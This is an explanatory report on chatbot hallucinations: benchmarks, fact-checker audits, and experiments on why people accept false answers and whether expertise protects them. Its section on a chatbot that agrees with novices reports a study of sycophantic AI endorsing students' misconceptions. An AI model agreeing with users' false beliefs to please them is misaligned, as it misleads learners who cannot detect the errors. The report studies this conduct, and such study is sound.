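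Developers can change the rate quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Changes between versions of the test are harder to interpret. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model on the previous version. A month later, its rate on the new version was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's had moved only from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis gave no reason for Argon's drop, so comparing a model's results across the two versions is not a safe way to measure its progress.

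Comparing a developer's own test with an outside one is harder still. A developer and an outside tester can report different rates without contradicting each other, because a rate depends on which questions they ask and which answers they count in the denominator. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave a figure of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on its internal hallucination test and then changed it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that OpenAI's technical document on the model does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations. OpenAI also published the highest scores the model achieved at any effort setting, and customers may not use that setting.

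### Tests of public chatbots

Fact-checkers have tested chatbots on current claims rather than specialist knowledge. In August 2026, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published a test of how models responded to false claims and fake content circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal disputes. It tested three versions of Gemini, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through developer interfaces rather than the public apps. Several models gave misinformation about the claims or images, both before and after Full Fact had published its own article on the subject.

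Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* later put the total at "dozens of major errors". These errors show that a published correction does not reliably fix a model's answer. The figure doesn't measure how often models are wrong about the news in general, because it is a count rather than a rate and every question concerned something that was already misleading people.

Full Fact then began a broader test, which it describes in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Every day for ten weeks, its staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots. Some were simple factual queries, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff compared the responses with their own benchmark answers and scored them by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

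Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Both errors are fact-conflicting hallucinations when they make the answer false, even if the statement was once true or is true elsewhere in the UK. The test also penalised faults that are not fact-conflicting hallucinations. For example, an answer that doesn't cite its sources loses marks for transparency but may be entirely correct.

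Asking a chatbot the same question every day can also reveal contradictions that a single run would miss. If its answers on Sunday and Monday contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, and a test on either day alone would be misleading. The contradiction isn't a context-conflicting hallucination, because the two answers come from separate conversations.

In January, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims about topics in the news for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The chatbots, which included ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Copilot, repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time. In August, the broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a similar test of false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that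 chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically.

The two tests used different claims, so they cannot show that chatbots improved between January and August. NPR also found that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, which may matter more. Google's summaries alone have 2.5 billion users a month, according to a company figure that Full Fact cites, so a test limited to chatbots would miss one of the most common ways people get AI-written answers.

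### Money, travel and medicine

The UK consumer organisation Which? tested AI tools on everyday consumer questions, including some about savings. Perplexity scored highest, ChatGPT second lowest and Meta AI lowest. One error concerned the ISA allowance, the amount a person in the UK can put into tax-free savings accounts each year.

Which? also found mistakes about travel. Copilot said passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed, which is false. Meta AI gave the wrong time limits and amounts for flight-delay compensation. ChatGPT said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without internal border checks. Insurance is mandatory only for people travelling on a visa, which UK residents do not need.

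These examples are clear fact-conflicting hallucinations because they contradict published rules. But Which? also criticised misleading statements and advice that favoured airlines, so a tool's overall score does not measure how many false statements it made. A tool could lose marks for leaving out an exception even if everything it said was true.

The AA-Omniscience figures do not fill the gap for medicine, because the headline rate combines health with five other subjects. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is therefore not its rate for health questions. The earlier study of invented SNOMED CT codes does concern medicine, but recalling the right catalogue number for a condition is a different task from answering a patient's question about it. Neither test includes the follow-up questions that a patient and a chatbot might ask each other.

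### Hard questions and web search

Testers tend to remove questions that every model answers correctly, because these don't help to compare models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed such "saturated" questions from AA-Omniscience and added new ones. Net scores fell by an average of two points, although no model had become worse. This makes sense for ranking models, but it makes the test harder than a typical sample of factual questions. Everyday error rates are therefore probably lower than those in the table, but no formula converts one into the other.

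Web search changes how many errors models make and why they make them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes an audit in which six commercial chatbots answered questions about stories from six regional BBC news services. Accuracy was 89–91% for most of the services but 79% for the Hindi one. The models often relied on English-language pages for news in other languages, and cited English Wikipedia more than any other source.

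Retrieval was the problem in more than 70% of the errors. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer. Retrieval failures differ from the recall failures that AA-Omniscience measures, and a model that does well without the web may still search badly. A search can also lead a model to a page that is wrong. If the model reports that page accurately, its answer is faithful but false, like the Sydney summary.

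The form of the question also affected accuracy. The audit's main scores came from multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell by 16–17% on average when the models had to write their own answers. Models that answered 88–96% of well-formed questions correctly got only 19–70% right when the question contained a subtle false premise. People who know little about a subject seem especially likely to ask such questions, but most accuracy tests use questions whose premises are true.

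### When the reference answer is wrong

A model can lose marks for a correct answer if the reference answer is mistaken or out of date. Yang and colleagues updated the answers to 238 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions (29%) to make the test more accurate. The October update to AA-Omniscience also revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a language-model agent wrote the 6,000 questions in the first version from academic and industry sources.

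Wrong reference answers distort the measured error rates of the most accurate models most. If 2% of a test's reference answers were wrong, they would make little difference to a model with 21 false answers per 100 questions, but they could account for all the apparent errors of a model with two. A difference between rates of 4% and 11% may therefore depend partly on the quality of the questions.

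Automatic question-writing also requires judgement. Bob Dylan won a Prince of Asturias Award in 2007, and Haruki Murakami won a Princess of Asturias Award in 2023, in a different category and after the Spanish prize had changed its name. Whether they share an award depends on how the database lists these prizes, and a logical rule will treat either version as established fact.

### Different errors under one name

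Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that even tests with perfect reference answers often combine errors that researchers should count separately. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as different from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

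They propose asking each question in many equivalent ways, with different wording, instructions and settings for picking the next token. Take the question about the mother of Afonso II, and suppose that the model first gives the wrong name. There are then three possible labels:

- If any version of the question produces the right name, the error is a "semantic illusion".
- If every version produces a wrong name and the model never expresses doubt, it is a "confabulation". This is narrower than NIST's use of the word.
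- If no version produces the right name but at least one makes the model express uncertainty, the label is "expressed uncertainty", which does not count as hallucination.

The first two labels separate failed recall from facts that the model probably lacks, much like the experiments on stored knowledge. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models and found that techniques for correcting hallucinations worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Methods for detecting hallucinations flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either, so part of their apparent success comes from detecting doubts the model had already expressed. About ten rewordings of a question were enough to give fairly stable labels. AA-Omniscience includes each question only once, so its results cannot be used to make these distinctions.

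The first label is easy to earn, however, because it requires only one right answer. On semantic-illusion questions, the two models typically answered correctly under only 13–17% of the rewordings, so a person who asks once would usually get a wrong answer. Some of the correct answers may also have been lucky guesses.

The third label is a bigger problem for anyone measuring how often models mislead people. Suppose a user asks who someone's mother is and the model confidently names the wrong person, but it would have replied "I don't know" to a different wording. Under the proposed definition, this is expressed uncertainty rather than a hallucination, although the user saw only the confident false answer. A count of misleading answers has to use the version of the question that the person actually asked, whereas the labels describe what a model can do across many versions.

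## What makes a false answer convincing?

A false answer misleads someone only if they accept it. Accepting a wrong answer from a model is called overreliance, and the way the answer reads can encourage it. Experiments usually change one feature of an answer, such as its tone or a warning beside it, and compare how people rate the versions.

### Fluent wording

In a study by communication scientists at Radboud University, people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

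Eloquence made up for the errors, but equal ratings alone do not show whether its effect was large or small. Suppose that fluent language adds F points to a rating, correct information adds A points, and the two effects are independent. The eloquent, wrong system then scores F − A points more than the curt, correct one, so equal ratings mean that F = A. If people mostly missed the errors, A was small, so F was small too. If they noticed the errors and lowered their ratings because of them, F must have been large.

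Fluency may make a false answer more convincing because readers mistake text that is easy to read for text that is accurate. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation for an earlier study in which people judged true tweets more quickly and accurately when AI had written them, but were worse at spotting false tweets by AI than false tweets by people. Easy reading could account for both results if it makes both true and false tweets more believable.

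### Small errors in a sensible answer

Some fluent falsehoods are more believable than others. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people in the US to rate the accuracy of 18 answers each. They took the questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and had GPT-3.5 write a correct answer to each question, one with a subtle falsehood and one with an obvious falsehood.

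One of the questions is what colour the Sun appears from space. The correct answer is white, and the subtly false answer is a "pale violet hue". In the obviously false answer, space agencies guard the Sun's colour closely, but recent revelations suggest it is neon green.

Each participant saw six answers of each kind. About half saw every answer with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

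| Version of the answer | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle falsehood | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious falsehood | 2.56 | 2.30 |

On average, people could tell the three versions apart, but they rated the subtle falsehoods above the midpoint of the scale even with a warning. The size of the falsehood affected ratings much more than the warning did. Without a warning, the gap between subtle and obvious falsehoods was 0.73 points, while the warning lowered the rating of subtle falsehoods by only 0.16 points. Some of the 0.73-point gap may come from style, because the obvious falsehoods also used more alarming language.

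Real hallucinations may be harder to spot than these falsehoods, which Nahar and colleagues got GPT-3.5 to write by presenting the task as a game. The claim about a violet Sun included the word "surprisingly", which might make a reader suspicious. The wrong answer about Afonso II's mother contained no such hint.

### Conversational manner

A chatbot can also deliver the same falsehood in a more or less conversational way. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, studied whether this affects how much people trust it. According to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), the researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant and asked each of them to submit one of a set of sample prompts. The assistant replied with false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style.

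People found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, even when it was blatantly wrong. One reply, for example, claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Most people still may not have believed that claim, even if the conversational style made it more credible.

Liao and Sundar argue that people normally assume machines lack human intuition and judgement, but that a conversational manner weakens this assumption. Sundar adds that a conversational reply seems tailored because it addresses the user's particular question.

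A German experiment from February 2024 suggests that the effect also occurs when people believe the source is human. In it, 1,059 adults read about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either in a chat that unfolded gradually with typing indicators or in a text shown all at once under headings. The researchers had expected the chat format to seem less objective, but people rated it as more objective and found the information more credible. This was true whether the supposed source was a chatbot or a human scientist. Doubts about machines cannot explain the result for the scientist, so Liao and Sundar's account is probably incomplete. The information was also entirely correct, so the chat format can raise confidence in true information as well as false.

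A friendly manner can increase or reduce overreliance on a chatbot. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its hallucinations. In another experiment, where people used a chatbot to search for information, warmth made them more likely to agree with incorrect answers. Politeness, warmth and a conversational manner may therefore have different effects, although all three could seem friendly. The tasks also differed, and someone working through a hard quiz may read more critically than someone trying out a health assistant.

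### Expressed confidence

OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks a confident wrong answer as worse than a hedged wrong one. This makes sense if people are more cautious about hedged answers, and a small master's thesis study from Aalborg University in Denmark suggests that they often are. Cecilie Ellegaard Jacobsen, Emma Holtegaard Hansen and Tania Argot asked 24 participants 20 yes-or-no questions. The participants used a custom chatbot based on ChatGPT. They rated confident answers as more credible, and were more likely to choose the chatbot as their main source of information when it sounded confident.

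But Aalborg University reports that some participants became sceptical when the chatbot seemed too confident, especially if it could not support its claims. Others found it more honest when it admitted that it was not sure. The study had only 24 participants, too few to reliably estimate how common each reaction is.

The comments about honesty suggest a possible side effect when a chatbot admits doubt. Readers may be more careful with that answer but trust the chatbot more in general. Its next confident answer could then be more convincing, even if it is wrong.

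Whether hedging helps therefore depends on how closely the hedged answers match the wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and it hedges 25 of the 100. A reader checks every hedged answer and accepts the rest.

| How the chatbot hedges | Errors the reader checks | Errors the reader accepts | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly when it is wrong | 15 | 5 | 7% |
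| At random | 5 | 15 | 20% |

The reader does the same amount of checking in both cases but accepts three times as many errors when the hedges are random. With random hedges, confident answers are wrong as often as hedged ones, so a confident tone is no evidence of accuracy. Real models probably fall between these two cases. For example, the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested with stated penalties showed some ability to recognize when they might be wrong but still answered too often.

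### General warnings

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The evidence on such notices looks contradictory. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the warning lowered the ratings of both kinds of falsehood and left the ratings of correct answers almost unchanged. An October 2023 test of a disclaimer on 508 other adults, by the German team that ran the 2024 sunscreen experiment, found no significant effect on how credible or trustworthy participants considered a chatbot. Two of the experiments already mentioned also tested warnings.

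| Experiment | What people read | When they saw the warning | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | 18 short answers, six of them correct | With every answer | Falsehoods seemed less accurate |
| German disclaimer experiment | One correct chat about sunscreen | Once, before the chat | No significant change in credibility or trustworthiness |
| Spearing and colleagues | One misleading article about economics | Once, after the article | No significant change in trust or in agreement with the article's claims |
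| Liao and Sundar | One false health answer | With the answer, as a small icon | The icon alone did not lower trust |

Everything in the German chat was true, which is the most important difference from Nahar and colleagues' experiment. The German experiment therefore does not show whether its disclaimer would have made people doubt a false answer. The two results agree on correct answers, since Nahar and colleagues' warning did not affect the ratings of those either.

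People may also have overlooked the German disclaimer, which said that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. 55% of participants failed a check of whether they remembered being told about the data sources. Excluding them did not substantially change the result, so inattention is not the whole explanation. Nahar and colleagues repeated their warning 18 times, each time next to a question about how accurate the answer was. That question, which ordinary chatbots don't ask, may have made people more critical.

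Nahar and colleagues' effect was also small enough for other experiments to miss. Across all the answers, the warning lowered the average rating from 3.28 to 3.14 and explained about 2% of the variation between participants. Cohen's f, a common measure of effect size, converts this share into

f = √(0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.14

The German researchers had decided in advance to disregard any effect below 0.15. The designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but the German researchers might have disregarded an effect like the one Nahar and colleagues found, even if the chat had contained falsehoods.

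Spearing and colleagues did use misleading text. They had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. Some readers then saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The disclaimer had no significant effect. But the researchers had only about 100 people in each group and designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.2 or more, so they could easily have missed one of 0.14.

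The article was also an argument about economic policy rather than a plain factual error. Readers may be able to correct a false claim about the colour of the Sun from memory, but a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes does not show them where a 529-word argument is weak. Together, the four experiments suggest that a general warning can help a little when people see it with every answer and are already thinking about accuracy. There is little reason to expect more from small print that users see every day.

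### Ratings and decisions

Spearing and colleagues gave one group a 174-word warning, before they read the article, explaining why AI systems produce biased or false information. The warning lowered general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce agreement with the article's claims. The researchers point out that even someone who distrusts AI may rely on an AI-generated claim that fits their existing beliefs. An experiment that measures only trust in a chatbot could therefore make a warning look more useful than it is.

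Nahar and colleagues also let participants like, dislike or share each answer, which comes closer to measuring behaviour. People liked and shared correct answers more than false ones. The warning increased dislikes but had no significant effect on likes or shares. These responses are only a rough guide to real decisions, because sharing an answer in a survey doesn't send it to anyone.

The participants who read about ginger and chemotherapy were trying out a health assistant, not choosing a cancer treatment. A patient would have much stronger reasons to check the claim, but might also want it to be true. A patient could also ask follow-up questions, whereas Liao and Sundar's participants each submitted a single prompt.

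Regular users also have past experience with chatbots, which a single exchange cannot reproduce. In the German disclaimer experiment, frequent chatbot users rated the chatbot as more trustworthy. The effect size was 0.28 for frequency of use and 0.55 for a positive attitude towards chatbots, compared with 0.07 for the disclaimer. Experience with mostly correct answers may build trust, but people who already trust chatbots may also use them more, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations.

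### Checking a specific claim

Liao and Sundar also tested whether people would become more sceptical if they could check an answer. They compared four versions of the assistant. One offered no way to verify its reply, one showed only the warning icon, one had an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the reply, and one required people to click such a button before continuing.

McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and that these people were also less likely to accept false claims. Nearly half of the participants checked the information when they had the option.

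If the button is optional, some of this difference may come from who chooses to click it. Someone who already doubts that ginger beats chemotherapy has more reason to check, and would probably have rated the assistant lower anyway. Requiring everyone to click avoids this problem but slows down every user, including those who received a correct answer.

A check can work where a general warning fails because it gives the reader evidence about the claim itself. Spearing and colleagues found a similar difference in a second experiment with about 620 people. Correcting a misleading article's claims after people had read it reduced its influence on their reasoning, while a general explanation beforehand again had no significant effect on its own. Only the two combined removed the article's influence entirely.

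Someone has to know which claim is wrong before they can correct it, and a new hallucination may have no correction yet. A verification tool has to find evidence when the user asks, and the user has to want to check the answer. These limits matter most for fact-conflicting hallucinations, because someone who asks a health question usually has no supplied text to compare the answer with.

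## Does knowing the subject protect a user?

People who know a subject well are harder to mislead about it, but they still accept many wrong answers. Three kinds of knowledge might protect a chatbot user: knowledge of the subject, of how chatbots fail, and of how to check a claim. A user can have one kind without the others. A pharmacist, for example, may know drug doses by heart but never have heard of hallucinations.

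Experts make fewer mistakes than novices even without a chatbot, so a low error rate among experts does not prove that their knowledge protected them from false answers. A better measure is how much a false answer lowers a person's accuracy:

harm = accuracy without the false answer − accuracy with it

If false answers mislead less knowledgeable people most, this drop should be larger for novices.

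### Learners and planted errors

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for learning introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. Every chatbot response had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus for using it.

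Even so, Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Participants who encountered errors averaged 25–30% accuracy on the practice problems, compared with 60–66% in a control group that did not. The drop was larger for people with less prior knowledge of statistics, as the claim predicts, and also for women.

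The pattern for reporting errors was different. According to Stevens News, the groups less likely to report them were people with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers. Prior knowledge may have helped some people solve a problem correctly without noticing the chatbot's error, or they may have noticed it and not bothered to report it. The study was also quasi-experimental, so some differences between groups may have causes other than the planted errors.

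The participants' own accounts help explain why they noticed so few errors. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which doesn't work for someone who has no beliefs about the subject, or wrong ones. Others were new to the topic and assumed the chatbot knew better.

Nagashima et al. (2026) point to studies in which students understood a concept better after correcting a flawed solution than after studying only correct ones. They conclude that an error's effect on learning depends on how learners engage with it. Most of the statistics learners could not benefit this way because they did not know there was an error to correct.

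A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that shorter replies helped learners detect errors involving logical fallacies. A careful reader can sometimes spot a fallacy from the text alone, but not a wrong date or formula. Shorter replies did not lead learners to consult other sources more. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt its wrong answers, but had mixed effects on how much they learned.

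### Junior and senior doctors

A study of 27 radiologists gives the clearest figures for the effect of expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked them to read 50 mammograms and rate each on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results:

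| Experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most, and moderately experienced ones did hardly any better. Even the very experienced ones correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

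These drops are measured against a right suggestion rather than no suggestion, so they don't quite match the harm defined above. The inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as the experts when the suggestion was right, perhaps because right suggestions helped them more. If so, part of their larger drop comes from losing that help. The study also used images and a simulated product, not a language model, so it measures deference to supposed AI advice rather than belief in a false statement about the world.

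Other medical studies found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. It also cites evidence that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. The difference between patients and doctors could be larger, because patients know much less than junior doctors, but these studies tested only people with medical training.

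### Students asked to find mistakes

Looking for errors helps, but it does not make up for gaps in knowledge. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 students on a power engineering course tried to identify three errors that ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model, had made in a standard circuit problem. Eleven found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. On average, the students found 56% of the errors.

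One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's answer, got the same wrong answer, and then didn't know how to proceed. Solving a problem independently is normally a good check, but it fails when the person and the model make the same mistake.

In *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, Dang and Nguyen asked 211 second-year economics and management students at a UK business school to evaluate an AI-generated response containing a factual error, as part of a graded assessment. Only 20% identified the error. Strong academic performance, skill at interpretation, good writing and scepticism about AI all predicted finding it, while applying memorised knowledge was less effective. Memorising a subject may therefore protect a user less than being able to reason about it, since a student who has memorised a definition may still not notice when a model misapplies it.

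### A wrong answer with the web one click away

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested how much being able to search the web helps people who doubt a chatbot. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with four options each, and showed a chatbot's answer beside every question. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong, in an order that varied between participants. People could question the chatbot further, press a button to search Google, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

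One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India, but the wrong version of the chatbot's answer was the Anopheles mosquito. Another question was which non-primates were the first shown to recognize themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong one was Asian elephants.

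Participants relied too much on the chatbot even when they had access to the web. The odds that a participant answered correctly were almost eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Odds here are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of an incorrect one. Giving the chatbot a warm manner roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer, though it had no significant effect on accuracy.

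The table shows which characteristics were associated with correct answers when the chatbot was wrong. It converts the statistical model's results into odds for a one-standard-deviation difference in each characteristic. The last column applies these odds to someone who would otherwise have a 25% chance of being right, the same as a random guess.

| Higher score on | Change in odds of a right answer | Chance of a right answer, starting from 25% |
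|---|---|---|
| Perceived difficulty of the question for the chatbot | × 2.5 | 45% |
| Chatbot literacy | × 1.5 | 33% |
| Confidence in one's own answer | × 1.5 | 33% |
| Trust in chatbots | × 0.7 | 19% |
| Familiarity with the topic | × 0.6 | 18% |

In the last row, people who felt more familiar with a topic did worse. This is weak evidence against the idea that subject knowledge protects people, because few if any of them were experts. Average familiarity ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 on a seven-point scale, so the comparison is mostly between people who knew nothing about a topic and people who had heard something about it.

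A little knowledge can make a wrong answer more believable. Many people have heard that mosquitoes kill more humans than any other animal. This is true because mosquitoes spread disease, but they are not man-eaters. Someone who remembers the fact and overlooks the word "man-eater" will find the chatbot's answer familiar. Participants also rated their familiarity with the topic after answering, so the chatbot's reply may have made it seem familiar.

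Whether people checked an answer depended far more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two participants visited at least one ordinary website for each of the six questions and 63 visited none, so almost three-quarters behaved the same way every time. People were no more likely to visit one when the chatbot was wrong. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit one, while neither familiarity with the topic nor chatbot literacy had a significant effect.

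Visiting more of these websites did not predict accuracy either. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants started from the chatbot's answer and accepted it as soon as one other source agreed. The choice of questions may also explain the result, because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. The result therefore applies best to questions on which web sources conflict, and less well to facts that anyone could check in an encyclopedia.

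People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall. But a given person did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the difference may come from who uses them rather than from the tools themselves.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 77 people answered quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips using a chatbot that supplied plausible misinformation. People who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the task carefully. Some accepted misinformation even after hesitating over it. Those who relied on it less made sure they understood the task and looked through the material in more detail. These habits are useful on any subject, but they take time.

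### Knowing how chatbots fail

Yazan and colleagues measured chatbot literacy by asking people how well they understood seven terms, including "token", "hallucination" and "retrieval-augmented generation". More literate participants didn't check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers think literacy may have helped participants judge what they read. Literacy had no significant effect when the chatbot was right.

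Studies disagree on whether experience with chatbots, as opposed to knowledge of the subject, helps users detect errors. Deutsch (2026) asked engineering students to accept or reject AI-generated solutions to physics problems, and found that those who used AI more often were worse at detecting hallucinations. In the statistics experiment, by contrast, people with more chatbot experience were more likely to report errors.

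Yazan and colleagues' data suggest how both results could be true. Frequent users had higher chatbot literacy (a correlation of 0.41) but also more trust in chatbots (0.33). When the chatbot was wrong, users with higher literacy tended to give better answers, while those with more trust tended to give worse ones. Experience could therefore help or hurt, depending on whether it increases literacy or trust more.

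Scepticism can also hurt users, because it leads them to reject correct answers. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected its answer whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when the chatbot was wrong but much worse when it was right.

Many users also misunderstand why chatbots fail. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), a survey of 63 students, many described AI as a research engine that makes something up when it can't find the answer in its "database". Someone who believes this may trust a chatbot on well-documented subjects, but models also misstate facts they have stored.

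### A chatbot that agrees with novices

Novices may also introduce the error themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning but were not fluent in it. Each student tried to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. For one program they used a chatbot that agreed with their misconceptions, and for the other they used a chatbot that corrected them.

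The students performed significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and corrected fewer of their false beliefs. When they brought a misconception to the conversation, 47.4% of their interactions with the agreeable chatbot led to unhelpful overreliance, compared with 3% with the corrective one. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them.

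The cause here was sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user by agreeing, rather than failed recall. Before either chatbot replied, software compared the student's message with the solutions and identified any misconception, so the agreeable chatbot endorsed beliefs that the system had already marked as false. Its statements may still contradict established knowledge, and a student could not tell from the reply whether sycophancy or failed recall was the cause.

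Bo and colleagues did not include experts, so they did not measure how much knowledge would have helped. Experts would probably give such a chatbot fewer misconceptions to agree with. Their knowledge would protect them before they read the answer, whereas in the other experiments it could only help people reject an answer they had already read.

### Experts on their own papers

Scientists know their own published work about as well as anyone knows a subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had ten scientists question a model about papers they had written. The model could retrieve the papers' text. The scientists first commented freely on the answers, then went through a checklist of error types.

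Without the checklist, all ten experts noticed places where the model had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed wrong details. One objected to an explanation of diffractive optics that listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction, the principle they work by. A reader without a background in optics could easily have accepted the explanation.

But only one of the ten noticed errors in the citations, and that was by chance, because the scientist's own name was wrong. With the checklist, eight identified such errors, according to the study's table of results. Some of the improvement may have come from looking a second time, since no group looked again without a checklist.

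The experts knew enough to catch a garbled author list in a reference to their own work, but most did not look at it closely. They concentrated on the science, where their knowledge was most useful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites research on deception that found people rarely question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. The Radboud University study of eloquent chatbots also found that people who knew the subject missed errors.

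Many of the mistakes in these answers were input-conflicting hallucinations, because the model had the papers to work from. The experiment shows that experts overlook errors they could catch, but not whether they overlook false statements about the world more or less often than misreports of documents.

### Do lay people receive less accurate answers?

The experiments so far have compared how people respond to the same errors. Less knowledgeable people would face an additional risk if models also gave them more false answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) preregistered a prediction that the quality of models' answers would depend on whether the user claimed to be a lay person or an expert. They also predicted that experts would receive fewer safety warnings.

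Five open models were asked 50 medical questions in four versions. One version gave no information about the user, and in the other three the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. A separate set of 50 safety questions used the same four versions.

| Stated identity | Average length of medical answers | Safety answers with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 188 words | 90.8% |
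| Patient | 259 words | 99.2% |
| Physician | 268 words | 94.4% |
| Researcher | 268 words | 89.6% |

Contrary to the predictions, answers to patients and physicians did not differ significantly in length, and neither expert identity significantly reduced warnings compared with giving no identity. Sadi and colleagues measured length instead of the completeness score they had planned, and did not check whether the answers in this test were correct, so the result does not show whether patients receive more false statements.

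More direct evidence comes from Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, who reported in 2026 that models perform worse for users who seem less educated or less proficient in English. Such users may not know less about the subject of their question, but if they do, they get worse answers and are also less able to spot the errors.

Another part of *Wrong with Confidence* suggests that the wording of a question may matter more than the user's stated identity. Sadi and colleagues removed the main person or thing from 142 factual questions, so a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Among the answers they gave, the share that was wrong rose from 39% to 52%.

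When questions were incomplete, though, the models answered fewer of them, so the share of all questions answered wrongly fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%. The share answered correctly fell more, from 59.9% to 31.8%. A person who asks vague questions would therefore get less useful information and have more reason to doubt each answer.

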